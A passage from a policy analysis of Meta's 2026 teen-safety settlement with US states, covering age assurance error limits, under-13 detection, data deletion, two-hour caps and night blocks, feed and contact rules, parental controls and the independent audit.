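In Britain, VPN downloads jumped when pornography sites had to introduce strict age checks in July 2025. The increase is a poor measure of evasion by minors, because many adults also use VPNs to avoid showing identification. France's communications regulator, Arcom, found that many children there evaded age limits with their parents' help, which better software can do little to prevent.

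Age inference also creates work for adults it wrongly classes as minors. Clipwell has 18 million adult users, so if its system misclassified 5% of them, 900,000 adults would face teenage restrictions. Many would appeal, and the obvious way to settle an appeal is to ask for identification. A company that chose inference to avoid collecting identity documents could therefore still end up with hundreds of thousands of them.

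Identity documents are a risk even when another company handles them. In October 2025, a breach at an outside age-verification company potentially exposed the government IDs of 70,000 users of Discord, a chat platform. Meta promises to delete identity documents within 30 days, which limits the damage from a breach but does not prevent one. Biometric Update's *Private effective age verification is possible* quoted the Australian trial's warning that some suppliers were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how individuals had proved their age. Such tools require companies to keep records they could otherwise delete.

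### One check on the device or one in every app?

Apple and Google, which run the two main app stores, oppose Meta's proposal for a single age check by the store. Google has interests on both sides because it also owns YouTube.

There is a strong privacy argument for a single check by the app store, because a teenager would not have to give a selfie or passport to each of ten apps. But the store would hold age information about every account holder, including adults who never use social media. Its signal would also reveal which users are children, even to apps with no safety reason to have that information. A double-blind credential like the French one would reveal less, but AFP notes that nothing like it exists in the United States.

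Privacy groups object to both approaches. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that every method makes people hand over sensitive information that links their identity to their online activity and can be leaked or misused. The objection is strongest against document checks and weakest against a self-declared age band, which is also the easiest to falsify.

The main weakness of an age check by the app store is that it misses some users. Google points out that Meta's proposal doesn't cover desktop computers or devices that families share, and might not work for apps that come with the phone. Clipwell would get no age signal from a 13-year-old who opens it in a laptop browser, and one who borrows a parent's tablet could appear to be 45. A check inside Clipwell would cover all of these users, but Clipwell would have to collect the evidence of age itself.

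The two approaches work better together. A device signal is most useful when someone signs up and Clipwell has no other information about them. After a few weeks, the account's behaviour becomes informative too, and it can reveal a child using a parent's tablet. If the device signal indicates an adult but the account's friends and posts suggest a 14-year-old, Clipwell should apply its teenage protections until the user passes a stronger check.

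## Meeting the age assurance terms of the Meta settlement

The settlement gives Meta one year to apply at least one age assurance method to every Facebook and Instagram user in the participating states and territories. The deadlines run from the first business day after the federal court entered the consent judgment. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) gives that day as 27 August 2026, so the first deadline is in late August 2027.

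Section II.A of the agreement requires Meta to sort the holders of new and existing accounts into under-13s, teenagers and adults. Meta may use software that infers age from activity if it is accurate enough, so it does not have to ask everyone for a passport or a selfie. Meta must also consider the age signals that Apple's and Google's systems send.

### Two sets of error limits

The agreement limits the U18 false positive rate, the share of teenagers whom a method wrongly classes as adults. The limits are stricter for methods that another company develops and licenses to customers than for methods that Meta develops itself.

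| Method | Age | Limit after one year | Limit after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought-in | 13–15 | 3% | 3% |
| Bought-in | 16–17 | 10% | 10% |
| Meta's own | 13–15 | 7% | 5% |
| Meta's own | 16–17 | 14% | 10% |

Some summaries of the agreement, including one by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), give 3% as the final limit for both kinds of method at ages 13 to 15. However, the clause the EFF quotes sets 5% for Meta's own methods.

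The looser limits apply only to methods that nobody else sells, such as a model trained on years of Instagram activity. If Meta develops or buys a method that uses "the same or functionally identical technology" as a product already on the market, the stricter limits for bought-in methods apply. A face scan would therefore have to meet the 3% limit even if Meta wrote the software.

These rates exclude teenagers who cheat. If 1,000 16-year-olds take a face scan, the software might mistake 80 of them for adults, and another 150 might pass because an older sibling sits in front of the camera. Only the 80 would count towards the limit, so Meta would meet it even though 23% of the group would have adult accounts.

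New York's rules, which Meta must also follow from January 2027, use narrower age groups than the settlement does. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, concluded that a company could meet both sets of limits at once, but meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other. New York lets a method misclassify up to 8% of 16-year-olds and 15% of 17-year-olds. With equal numbers of each age, a method at those limits would average 11.5%, which is too high for the settlement. A method that misclassified 4% of 16-year-olds and 16% of 17-year-olds would average 10% and satisfy the settlement, but it would break New York's limit for 17-year-olds.

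New York and the settlement also measure different things. According to ComplexDiscovery, New York applies its percentages twice, once excluding inconclusive checks and once including them. It also sets a minimum rate for detecting circumvention, while the settlement lists measures Meta must take against it. Utah's SB 194 would require 95% accuracy overall, but a court has blocked it while NetChoice's challenge continues.

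### Testing and the advantage of buying

An accredited outside tester must test every method once a year. If Meta buys a method from another company and the method's certificate is up to date, Meta is also presumed to comply with the accuracy rules for users it checks with that method. A state that suspected too many errors would then need strong enough evidence to overcome that presumption.

Meta keeps the presumption only if it follows the supplier's specifications, uses the tested settings, and gives testers complete and accurate information. It also must not interfere with the method or wilfully ignore conditions that make it less effective. Suppose a face scan was certified with a pass mark of 25. If Meta lowered the mark to 20 because too many young adults were failing, it would no longer be using the tested settings and would lose the presumption.

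Meta's own methods get no presumption, and Meta must supervise them continuously to make sure they work as intended. After the second year, their only numerical advantage is two percentage points at ages 13 to 15. Meta may still prefer them because it can run them on existing accounts without asking hundreds of millions of people for a selfie.

### Unchecked users, repeat attempts and appeals

New users get default protections until Meta has assessed their age. If Meta hasn't done so 14 days after they open the account, it must treat them as teen users, whatever age they stated. EFF takes this to include people who say they are adults. But the clause makes an exception for people who say so and refers to a separate set of protections, so an adult who ignores the check may not face every teen restriction.

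The rule for existing users who decline a check is less clear. EFF thinks Meta will probably have to treat them as teenagers too, unless it can establish their age from information it already has. A Facebook account that is more than 18 years old would be good evidence. Any method based on such information would still have to meet the accuracy limits.

Meta must limit how many times a person can try an age check, since repeated attempts can greatly increase the chance of passing. If a 15-year-old had a 3% chance of passing a face scan each time, and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give a 26% chance of passing at least once. For a 17-year-old with a 10% chance each time, it would be 65%. Real attempts are not independent, since the face stays the same, but a teenager can change the lighting, angle or make-up. Australia's regulator found platforms allowing repeated attempts.

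After a user passes an age check, Meta must monitor the account for signs that the user got round it, such as a supposed adult behaving like a 14-year-old. If it finds such signs, it must ask for a second check using a different method. A suspected teenager can refuse the second check and accept teenage settings instead.

Adults whom Meta has wrongly classed as minors can appeal. The agreement requires a clear and conspicuous way to appeal and a "timely" decision with reasons. It does not define "timely", so an adult who needs Facebook late at night for work may not know whether a decision will take an hour or a month.

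### How many people end up in the wrong group?

This example is illustrative and does not use Meta's numbers. A platform has one million users aged 13 to 15, one million aged 16 and 17, and 20 million adults. It uses an age assurance method bought from another company, with error rates exactly at the limits.

- Ages 13 to 15: 3% of one million is 30,000 teenagers classed as adults.
- Ages 16 and 17: 10% of one million is 100,000 teenagers classed as adults.
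- Total: 130,000 teenagers lose the teenage protections, and 1,870,000 keep them.

Now suppose the method also classes 5% of adults as teenagers. The platform has 20 million adults, ten times the number of teenagers, so this error affects one million people. The platform then has 2,870,000 accounts in teenage settings, about 35% of which belong to adults. The next table shows how the result changes with the error rate for adults.

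| Adults classed as teenagers | Number of adults | Share of accounts in teenage settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 10% |
| 5% | 1,000,000 | 35% |
| 10% | 2,000,000 | 52% |

The platform complies with the error limits in every row. The agreement limits how often teenagers can be classed as adults, but sets no limit on adults classed as teenagers. A method that classed every user as a teenager would have a U18 false positive rate of zero.

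The easiest way to reduce the first error is to make the check harder for everyone to pass, which increases the second. In the earlier bell-curve example, Clipwell's face scan with a pass mark of 18 would misclassify about 6% of users aged 13 to 15 and 28% of those aged 16 and 17, well over both limits. Raising the mark to 21 would cut those rates to less than 1% and about 4%, but most 19-year-olds would then fail.

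Meta has a commercial reason to avoid placing adults in teenage settings, since they would spend less time in its apps and might leave. It can also offer a second check to adults who fail the first. But commercial interest is a weak safeguard, so a company or legislature that copies these limits should also limit the share of adults wrongly placed in teenage settings. Clipwell, for example, could promise that no more than 2% of adults would remain in those settings after a second check, and publish the rate for 18- to 24-year-olds separately.

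### Finding children under 13

Facebook and Instagram ban children under 13, so the plan for this group is to find their accounts and delete them. Meta must build what the agreement calls a U13 Age Model, software that predicts which users are under 13. The work has three stages:

1. In the first year, Meta develops, trains and tests a prototype. It reports the results to the independent auditor, including how the model compares with its existing methods.
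2. At the end of that year, Meta sets a "reasonably achievable" enforcement target for the second year. It uses the model on all Facebook and Instagram accounts to help meet the target, and explains any shortfall to the auditor.
3. It repeats the process for the third year.

Meta must use its best efforts to reduce the model's false positive rate to the lowest that any qualifying commercial method has achieved, whereas the limits for teenagers are fixed figures. Meta must also look for other children among the friends of the under-13s it detects, and certify each year how many under-13 accounts it has acted on.

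The yearly targets are a weak measure of success because Meta sets them and they are based on removals. If 400,000 children had accounts and Meta aimed to remove 100,000, it could meet its target while three-quarters of the children kept their accounts. A child who was removed and opened a new account the next day could be removed again and counted in the following year's total. Regular estimates of how many under-13s remain would be harder to produce but much more informative to the states.

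Training the model requires children's data, which is why the attorneys general released their COPPA claims. The release also covers future claims and claims under similar state laws. It applies only to data that Meta keeps solely to improve how it detects and removes under-13s, not to data it uses for advertising, marketing or optimising its algorithms. Joshua Wurtzel, a lawyer cited by ComplexDiscovery, said Meta would lose this protection if it went beyond the permitted uses.

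The release does not bind the federal government, so Meta also relies on the FTC's COPPA enforcement policy statement of February 2026. In it, the agency says it will not bring COPPA cases against general-audience services for collecting personal information without first asking a parent, if the purpose is to determine a user's age. The company must use the information only for that purpose, delete it promptly afterwards, keep it secure and explain the practice in its privacy policy. Any outside provider must give written assurances that it will do the same with the data, and the method must be likely to give reasonably accurate results.

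It is unclear whether these conditions allow Meta to train a model. The statement protects collection "for the purpose of determining a user's age", but Meta would keep one child's data to recognise other children. The FTC could accept this as part of checking ages, or decide that Meta should have deleted the data once it knew the first child's age.

The statement is also temporary, lasting only until the FTC publishes final amendments on age verification or withdraws it. The FTC adopted it by two votes to none and plans to review the COPPA rule itself. Meta's duty to build the prototype depends on both the states' release and the continued application of the statement, so that duty could end if the FTC withdrew the statement. Even a new rule that favoured age checks would replace the statement, and the two sides might then disagree about whether Meta still had to build the prototype. The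 error limits for teenagers are not subject to these conditions.

Clipwell could rely on the FTC statement if it met the conditions, but the states' release covers only Meta and its related companies and people. Clipwell would also have to prepare for its checks to identify some users as children. The FTC points out that if a check identifies a user as 11, the company has actual knowledge that the user is a child, and COPPA's duties then apply.

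### Which data Meta must delete

Meta and its suppliers may keep data from age checks only for as long as they need to determine someone's age. They must then immediately queue it for deletion and delete it within "a reasonable period of time", which the agreement does not define. They must encrypt the data in storage and in transit.

| Data | Rule |
|---|---|
| Data collected solely for an age check, such as a selfie | Delete after the check |
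| Under-13s' data needed for the U13 Age Model | Meta may keep it to develop, train, test and measure the model |
| Records of which method a user went through | Meta may keep them while it needs them to detect circumvention, then has 90 days to delete them |
| Stated age, date of birth and the result of the check | The deletion rule does not apply |

Meta can keep records for more than 90 days, because the limit starts only when it no longer needs them. The word "solely" in the first row leaves a larger gap. Age inference uses posts, friendships and viewing habits that Meta already collects to run its feeds and sell advertising. Since Meta did not collect this data solely to check ages, the deletion rule does not cover it. The rule therefore mainly protects people who submit a selfie or a document, and does very little for those whose age Meta infers from their activity.

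The agreement also commits both sides to discuss changes to the data rules if Meta needs them to make its checks more effective. Texas's separate deal requires stricter age assurance too, but the state did not say in its announcement how Meta must handle the data.

### The argument over checking every adult

Privacy groups object that millions of adults will have to go through an age check because of rules meant for teenagers. EFF argues that the checks threaten everyone's anonymity and privacy and give adults nothing in return. It also notes that the attorneys general did not rule out accessing the data that Meta will have to collect and keep. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the terms would force Meta into "much more data collection and surveillance of all their users" (Jackson, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, 2026).

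The states want the checks because the protections don't help a teenager whom Meta believes to be 25. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta* lists the age assurance framework first among Meta's new duties. The states had sued over the data of children under 13, who could open accounts simply by entering a false date of birth. A company can't find minors who pose as adults without examining the accounts of people who say they are adults. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for stricter rules, listed "robust age assurance" among the protections her organisation had long sought.

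The states are right that some check on adult accounts is unavoidable. How much privacy an adult loses depends on the method. Someone who has used Facebook under their own name since 2007 reveals little more when software concludes that they are over 18, because Meta already knows who they are and holds the information. A person who runs an anonymous account about domestic abuse or their sexuality has much more to lose if the software gets their age wrong and the appeal requires a passport. Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whose work ComplexDiscovery cites, wrote that facial estimation is more likely to misclassify trans and nonbinary people, people of colour and people whose disabilities affect their appearance. These users would also need to appeal most often.

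A limit on how many adults are wrongly classed as teenagers would reduce the number of such appeals, and letting people prove they are adults without giving their names would make the remaining appeals safer. The agreement requires neither measure, but Meta could adopt both without violating it.

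## Setting time limits, night blocks, feeds and contact rules

Once Meta classifies someone as a teen user, Sections II.B to II.G of the settlement govern when they can use Facebook and Instagram, what they see, who can contact them and what their parents find out. A supervising parent can relax many of these settings, but the teen usually can't.

| Term | Default for teen users | Who can change it | Main exceptions |
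|---|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across both apps | A supervising parent can relax it | Messaging, settings, videos of 22 minutes or more |
| Night block | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | A supervising parent can relax it | Messaging, settings |
| School hours | No push notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays, 15 August to 15 June | A supervising parent | Messages, security alerts |
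| Prompts | A notice after 15 minutes of continuous use, pauses at 60 and 90 minutes a day | Meta can redesign them after a documented assessment | None |
| Home feed | Personalised | The teenager or a supervising parent can choose a chronological feed | Applies to the home feed only |
| Autoplay | On | The teenager or a supervising parent can turn it off | None |
| Like counts | Hidden on everyone's posts | A supervising parent | None |
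| Cosmetic filters | Banned | No parental option | Fantasy, parody and ordinary make-up effects |

Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the prompts and the chronological option, and until late February 2027 for most other changes to the apps, according to PPC Land (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta had begun some of these changes before the deal.

Unlike most of the terms, the daily limit and night block last only five years. The five years start when Meta has introduced both or at the February deadline, whichever comes first, so these limits could expire by early 2032. They become stricter and last longer if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent terms.

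### What counts towards the two hours

When the daily allowance runs out, the teenager loses access to feeds, Stories and Reels (Instagram's short videos) but can still send messages, change settings and watch long videos. The allowance resets at midnight local time.

To count as long, a video must run for at least 22 minutes, about the length of a half-hour television episode without advertisements. Meta must also be confident that nobody has stretched it artificially. A compilation of short clips or a ten-minute video followed by a still image doesn't qualify.

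PPC Land points out that this exemption gives Meta a reason to steer teenagers towards long videos and sell advertising there. When a teenager reaches the limit, the agreement bars Meta from suggesting that they watch a long video, open messages or switch to its other app. But Meta could still promote long videos earlier in the day.

Only a supervising parent can approve more time, and Meta must ask how long the change should last: today, a week, 30 days or until someone changes it back. The last option lets a parent remove the limit indefinitely with one tap.

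All of a teenager's accounts share one time allowance. This is easy to enforce if the teenager has linked them. For unlinked accounts, Meta must use software that looks for a shared device, phone number or email address, a process the agreement calls soft matching.

### A school day with two accounts

Dana is an imaginary 15-year-old in Ohio, one of the participating states. She has two Instagram accounts, one in her own name and one for her drawings, and uses both on the same phone. She also has a Facebook account. No parent supervises any of these accounts. The table describes her day on a Tuesday in March 2027, assuming Meta has matched all her accounts.

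| Time | What Dana does | Minutes that count | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.40 a.m. | Scrolls through Instagram for 20 minutes | 20 | 20 |
| 10.15 a.m. | Gets a friend's message in class, but no notification about a comment on her photo | 0 | 20 |
| 12.10 p.m. | Uses her drawing account for 25 minutes at lunch | 25 | 45 |
| 3.30 p.m. | Watches short videos on Facebook for 30 minutes, with a pause when her total reaches 60 | 30 | 75 |
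| 5 p.m. | Watches a 25-minute video on Instagram | 0 | 75 |
| 8 p.m. | Scrolls for 45 minutes, with a pause at 90, until the apps cut her off | 45 | 120 |
| 8.45 p.m. | Messages friends for 40 minutes | 0 | 120 |
| 9.25 p.m. | Watches a 40-minute video | 0 | 120 |

Dana has spent three hours and 45 minutes in Meta's apps, but only two of those hours count toward her daily allowance. The allowance resets at midnight, but she can't use it until 6 a.m.

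The default school-hours setting hardly affected her use because it mutes notifications but leaves the apps open. She could have used her whole time allowance in class. A supervising parent can block everything except messaging during those hours.

Her second account matters more. If she had opened it on an old tablet with a new email address, Meta might not have linked it to her first, and she would have had another two hours on it.

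It is unclear whether a friend's message at 11.30 p.m. would make Dana's phone buzz. PPC Land says push notifications stop from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., except for urgent security and integrity notices, but Meta says the night restrictions don't apply to its direct messaging features. Either way, she could open the app and read the message at any hour.

### Do prompts and caps reduce use?

Prompts have a poor record of reducing screen time. In 2023 TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could pass by entering a code. In TikTok's own tests, average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to internal documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against the company, which NPR described in *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* (2024).

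Very few teenagers used Instagram's "take a break" reminder when they had to turn it on themselves. Meta later turned it on by default for teenagers, but they could swipe it away (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*). In January 2024, Instagram added a black screen that appeared after ten minutes of use late at night. Teenagers could not turn it off, according to Fortune (2024), but it only suggested that they stop.

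The settlement's pauses must become longer or more prominent as the day goes on, so they may work better than TikTok's prompt. But unless they are hard to dismiss, they will probably reduce use by minutes at most. The two-hour cut-off differs because it gives the teenager no button to continue.

A two-hour cap would mainly limit heavy users. A teenager who spent the TikTok figure of 108.5 minutes a day on Meta's apps would never reach it. Common Sense Media's estimate of nearly two hours a day covers feeds of every kind, so the typical teenager probably spends well under two hours on Instagram and Facebook alone.

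In late 2019, China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on ordinary days and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle et al., 2023) compared records from before and after the change, covering more than 7 billion hours of play. An account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rule as before it. The researchers had decided in advance that anything less than a doubling was too small to matter, so they concluded that heavy gaming had not meaningfully changed.

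The study's data did not separate minors from adults, so adults' play could have hidden a real fall in play among children. The data also did not show which games had applied the rule. The study is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to make an entire industry comply than of what happens when one company locks an account.

South Korea's shutdown policy is closer to Meta's night block. From 2011, it barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., the same hours as in the settlement. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents* (Choi et al., 2018) found that the policy's effect on teenagers' internet use was too small to matter in practice. The policy left the rest of the internet open, as Meta's block will.

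Evidence is mixed on whether teenagers benefit if a cap does reduce their total use. Christopher Ferguson's pooled average effect across experiments was close to zero, but some trials of moderate limits have found improvements. In *No More FOMO* (2018), Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked some of 143 American students to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each per day. After three weeks, loneliness and depression had fallen more in this group than among students who carried on as usual.

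Helen Thai and colleagues studied 220 people aged 17 to 25 who had symptoms of anxiety or depression and used social media for at least two hours a day (*Reducing Social Media Use Improves Appearance and Weight Esteem in Youth With Emotional Distress*, 2023). The group given a target of one hour a day averaged 78 minutes, compared with 188 minutes in the other group, and its members' rating of their own appearance rose from 2.95 to 3.15 on a five-point scale.

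These participants were mostly older than Dana, had agreed to cut down, and reduced their use across several apps. A 15-year-old whom Instagram locks out at 8.45 p.m. has not agreed to cut down and can still open TikTok. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the Oakland trial, told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips that teenagers may stop at two hours and still be distressed, because the design leaves them wanting more.

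The cap should reduce heavy use of Instagram and Facebook, since Meta controls the accounts and an outsider will check. There is much less reason to expect better sleep or mood while teenagers can still use other apps. Meta itself says that restricted teenagers "simply move to another" app.

### Notifications in class and at night

Notifications deserve more emphasis than the agreement gives them. Common Sense Media's *Constant Companion* (2023) recorded activity on the Android phones of about 200 young people aged 11 to 17. On a typical day, half of them received at least 237 notifications, and about a quarter of all notifications arrived during school hours. Teenagers who mute notifications can still open the app and use it as before.

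However, blocking all notifications can increase anxiety. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Nicholas Fitz and colleagues, 2019) reports a two-week experiment with 237 smartphone users in India. People who received notifications in three daily batches felt more attentive and less stressed than those who received them as usual. Those who received none gained little and became more anxious about missing something.

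The participants were adults, so the result may not hold for 15-year-olds. It still offers some support for muting notifications about likes and new videos during school hours while exempting messages from friends. But with that exemption, a busy group chat can interrupt a lesson 30 times. A company that wanted to go further than the settlement could hold ordinary messages until lunch and deliver only a parent's immediately.

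### The feed remains personalised unless someone changes it

The agreement leaves the personalised feed as the default but requires a chronological alternative with posts from friends and accounts the teenager follows. Meta must offer the choice within ten days of identifying a new teen account and every 90 days afterwards, unless the teenager turns the reminders off. It may not preselect either option. If a parent sets the chronological feed, the teenager needs the parent's approval to switch back.

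The autoplay setting must be no more than three taps or swipes away. The deal leaves in place infinite scroll, which loads more posts whenever the user nears the bottom of the feed. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, named infinite scroll among the problems the deal does not address.

The best evidence on chronological feeds comes from a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram. For three months around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched some consenting adult users to chronological feeds and left others with the usual algorithm. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) reports that the switch substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms. The reduction was much larger than the 1.5 minutes from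 TikTok's prompt.

The change also had drawbacks. People with chronological feeds saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both apps, although they saw less uncivil language on Facebook. Nobody has run an equally large public experiment on teenagers, whose friends and interests differ from adults'.

Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that the opt-in was a "major missed opportunity" because few users change their default settings. She added that people dislike chronological feeds, and said she would have preferred a feed that users could build from topics and people they choose. The requirement also covers only the home feed, so Meta can keep recommending posts elsewhere in the apps.

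Meta says that 97% of teenagers under 16 stay within the built-in restrictions of Teen Accounts, according to WTOP's *Meta expands teen accounts to Facebook and Messenger* (2025). Some of them stay because they need a parent's permission to loosen a restriction, and the figure leaves out teenagers who signed up as adults. Even so, a setting that is on from the start will reach far more people than one they have to find.

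Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, is more favourable. He told Bansal and Hendrix that the ability to turn off algorithmic feeds was one of the protections young people had demanded for years. The regular, neutral prompts should also lead more teenagers to turn them off than a switch buried in a menu would. The prompts would be a fair compromise if Meta had to publish how many teenagers accept. To change what most teenagers see, a standard needs to make the chronological feed the default and let them switch to the algorithmic one.

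The New Mexico judge had declined to restrict recommendation algorithms, so the states' best chance of getting restrictions was an agreement with Meta. But Meta had little reason to accept restrictions that would so directly reduce users' viewing time.

### Like counts and cosmetic filters

Teenagers will no longer see like or reaction counts on any post, including their own, unless a supervising parent allows it. This is meant to reduce comparison with others. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (2021) reported that hiding likes in a Meta pilot did not change overall measures of young users' well-being. The setting does little harm, but a company should not present it as a mental health measure without better results.

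The filter ban covers effects that reshape a face in ways only cosmetic surgery or extreme make-up could achieve. It prohibits a filter that narrows Dana's jaw but allows one that gives her elf ears. Filters can also smooth skin, as long as they don't alter the structure of the face or meaningfully change skin tone. Because borderline cases are hard to define in words, the states had two months to send Meta examples of prohibited and allowed filters.

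Meta has restricted surgery-style filters for teenagers since 2019, according to EFF (2026), so the main additions are the states' examples and the power to enforce the rule. A teenager can still edit a photo in another app and upload it.

### Harmful content and the six-hour target

Meta must maintain its 13+ content setting and keep teenagers away from accounts that regularly post sexual content or material on restricted goods, suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Instagram already has these measures, and Facebook must have them by the February deadline.

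The agreement also covers Sensitive Aggregate Content, which is acceptable in a single post but may be harmful in quantity. Examples include posts about weight loss, muscular bodies and personal experience of distress. Meta must interrupt repeated exposure to them. If Dana watches one diet video, Meta doesn't need to do anything, but it should change a feed that contains 40 of them.

Béjar objects that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm", since most of the definitions in its content terms refer to Meta's own policies. EFF instead fears that the states will have too much influence over those policies. It notes that Meta has used its rules on restricted goods to remove information about abortion medication and has applied its nudity rules inconsistently to posts about breast cancer and self-examination. An attorney general could now threaten to sue over such posts, and Meta might remove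 them from teenagers' feeds to avoid a dispute.

Both concerns are reasonable, but they limit each other. An attorney general who wanted a post about contraception hidden would have to argue that Meta's policies already prohibit it. For the same reason, the states would find it hard to demand action on a harm that Meta's policies leave out. A clearer clause would have named the harms to measure and listed health information that must stay available.

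Meta must have processes designed to decide within six hours on at least 90% of the harmful posts that teenagers report in English or Spanish. It must tell the teenager the result, and if it finds no violation, the teenager can appeal. The six-hour target is much shorter than the three days MySpace allowed itself in 2008.

The target could still be met if 100 out of 1,000 reports waited a week, and those could include the most difficult ones. It also doesn't measure whether decisions are right. Anyone who copies this term should add a maximum time for the slowest cases and have outsiders recheck a sample of decisions.

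### Contact with adults

Meta must keep the private default settings and the restrictions on suspicious adults that came with Teen Accounts. It also promises to monitor teenagers' message threads for signs of suspicious accounts and to make it harder for suspicious adults to find or follow teenagers.

These rules only work after Meta has noticed something wrong with the adult. If a 40-year-old with a clean record opens a new account and writes to Dana before his behaviour has triggered a warning, the restriction on suspicious adults does not stop him. New Mexico's order would block his message, because it covers every adult the teenager isn't connected to. Meta doesn't have to judge the adult's intentions to apply it, and an investigator can test it with two accounts in a few minutes.

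Under the stricter rule, a new coach or employer could not message a teenager first. This seems a small inconvenience, as the teenager can add them and then receive their messages. For Clipwell, allowing messages only from connected accounts would be safer than blocking only suspicious accounts, and easier to check.

The settlement relies partly on parents to spot risky contact. A supervising parent gets a daily notice when the teenager communicates with an adult for the first time, with a link to that adult's profile. Parents also get a warning if Meta thinks an account's user is likely to attempt financial blackmail with intimate images or to behave inappropriately with children. These notices could help parents stop an approach early, but a daily notice may arrive hours after a blackmailer has obtained a photo.

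### How many parents will use the controls?

A supervising parent receives a great deal of information:

- how long the teenager spends in each app, in messages and on long videos;
- the usernames of the teenager's connections, of people who message them and of anyone they report;
- alerts about repeated searches for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders;
- notice of any second account that the teenager links or that Meta matches.

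Meta must keep encouraging parents to enrol and may not steer them towards settings looser than the defaults. It must also check that a supposed parent is an adult and limit how many teenagers one person can supervise. Neither measure proves that the adult is the teenager's parent, and EFF says Meta has no good way to find out.

Few families have used such tools. The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on by the end of 2022, and that only a single-digit percentage of their parents had adjusted any settings. That month Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a Senate hearing that about 200,000 parents used Snapchat's parental controls, while the app had around 20 million teenage users in the United States. Use may have risen since, particularly as Teen Accounts now give teenagers a reason to ask for supervision.

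Critics of the settlement say it relies too much on these parents. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that families should not have to rely on "parents policing their kids". Josh Golin of Fairplay wanted the deal to restrict harmful features instead of offering parents tools.

The objection is right about only some of the terms. If nobody supervises Dana, she still has a two-hour limit, a night block, a private account and hidden like counts, and these protections are strongest when parents do nothing. But the feed and autoplay stay as Meta designed them until Dana or a parent changes them, and nobody receives the notices about adults. If 10% of teenagers were supervised, the other 90% would still have the time limit, but nobody would receive a notice about a stranger who wrote to them.

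### What teenagers give up

EFF's main complaint is that the settlement takes control away from teenagers, who use social media for research, campaigning and paid work as well as entertainment. Some have jobs that leave only late evenings free. EFF wants everyone to be able to set their own time limits and scheduled breaks.

The states argue for fixed limits because optional tools, such as the "take a break" reminder, have mostly gone unused. A 15-year-old who can lift a limit when she most wants to keep scrolling will probably do so. The fixed limits also leave messaging and long videos available, which preserves some of the uses EFF describes, but they would still restrict a teenager who runs a shop or a campaign through Instagram posts.

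The harder problem is that Dana must link her account to a parent's if she needs another half hour for a school project. The parent then sees whom she follows and who writes to her. This may be acceptable for most families, but a gay teenager could lose his home if his parents learned from this information that he was gay. EFF calls this a trade-off of privacy for flexibility. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar point to Jackson, though she finds several of the terms reasonable.

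Enforcing the limits also means Meta has to monitor users more, because it has to match accounts that belong to the same person. This is hard to avoid if two accounts are to share one allowance. A standard could reduce the privacy risk by barring the use of matching data for advertising.

Sharing a teenager's contacts with a parent is much easier to avoid, because a parent can approve extra time without knowing who her friends are. Clipwell could let a parent extend the limit with a code, and share the teenager's contact list only if she separately agrees. It could also give every teenager two extra half-hours a week without anyone's permission. Heavy use would still be limited, but a teenager with a deadline or a difficult home could get more time without exposing her messages.

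## Checking that the terms are carried out

Dana, the imaginary 15-year-old, loses access after two hours only if Meta's software matches her accounts and counts her minutes correctly. An outsider with a phone can test some of this, but Meta holds most of the evidence. The settlement therefore appoints an independent auditor for the teen protections as a whole, in addition to the yearly tests of age assurance methods. Swift (2026) reported for the news service MLex that Meta whistleblowers and others see the auditor as a key part of the deal, though nobody thinks the provision is perfect.

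### How the audit works

Section III of the agreement sets out the audit in five steps:

1. **Selection.** A State Committee of up to six attorneys general's offices, drawn from both parties, agrees with Meta on a qualified outside auditor.
2. **Work plan.** The auditor sets out how it will examine Meta's compliance.
3. **Access.** Meta opens its staff, systems, internal documents and raw data to the auditor, as far as the auditor needs them to evaluate how Meta has carried out the terms.
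4. **Reports.** The auditor prepares a draft and then a final report. It can also take concerns straight to the State Committee.
5. **Correction.** If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a corrective plan that the auditor approves.

Meta and the states had 60 days from 27 August 2026, until 26 October, to choose the auditor. Neither appears to have announced a name by early December.

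Meta has to carry out an approved corrective plan, but it can ignore the auditor's other recommendations. Suppose the auditor finds that Meta's software fails to link a third of teenagers' second accounts. Meta must fix this if the auditor calls it a material weakness, but can decline if the auditor only suggests a better way to match accounts. The term "material weakness" comes from financial auditing, where it means a flaw serious enough to let a significant error go unnoticed. How much Meta has to fix depends largely on how readily the auditor uses the term.

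The audit also ends halfway through the ten-year agreement. Fortune (2026) puts the auditor's term at five years, and the audit will produce five reports, which suggests about one a year. After the audit ends, the states will have to find failures themselves.

### What the public will learn

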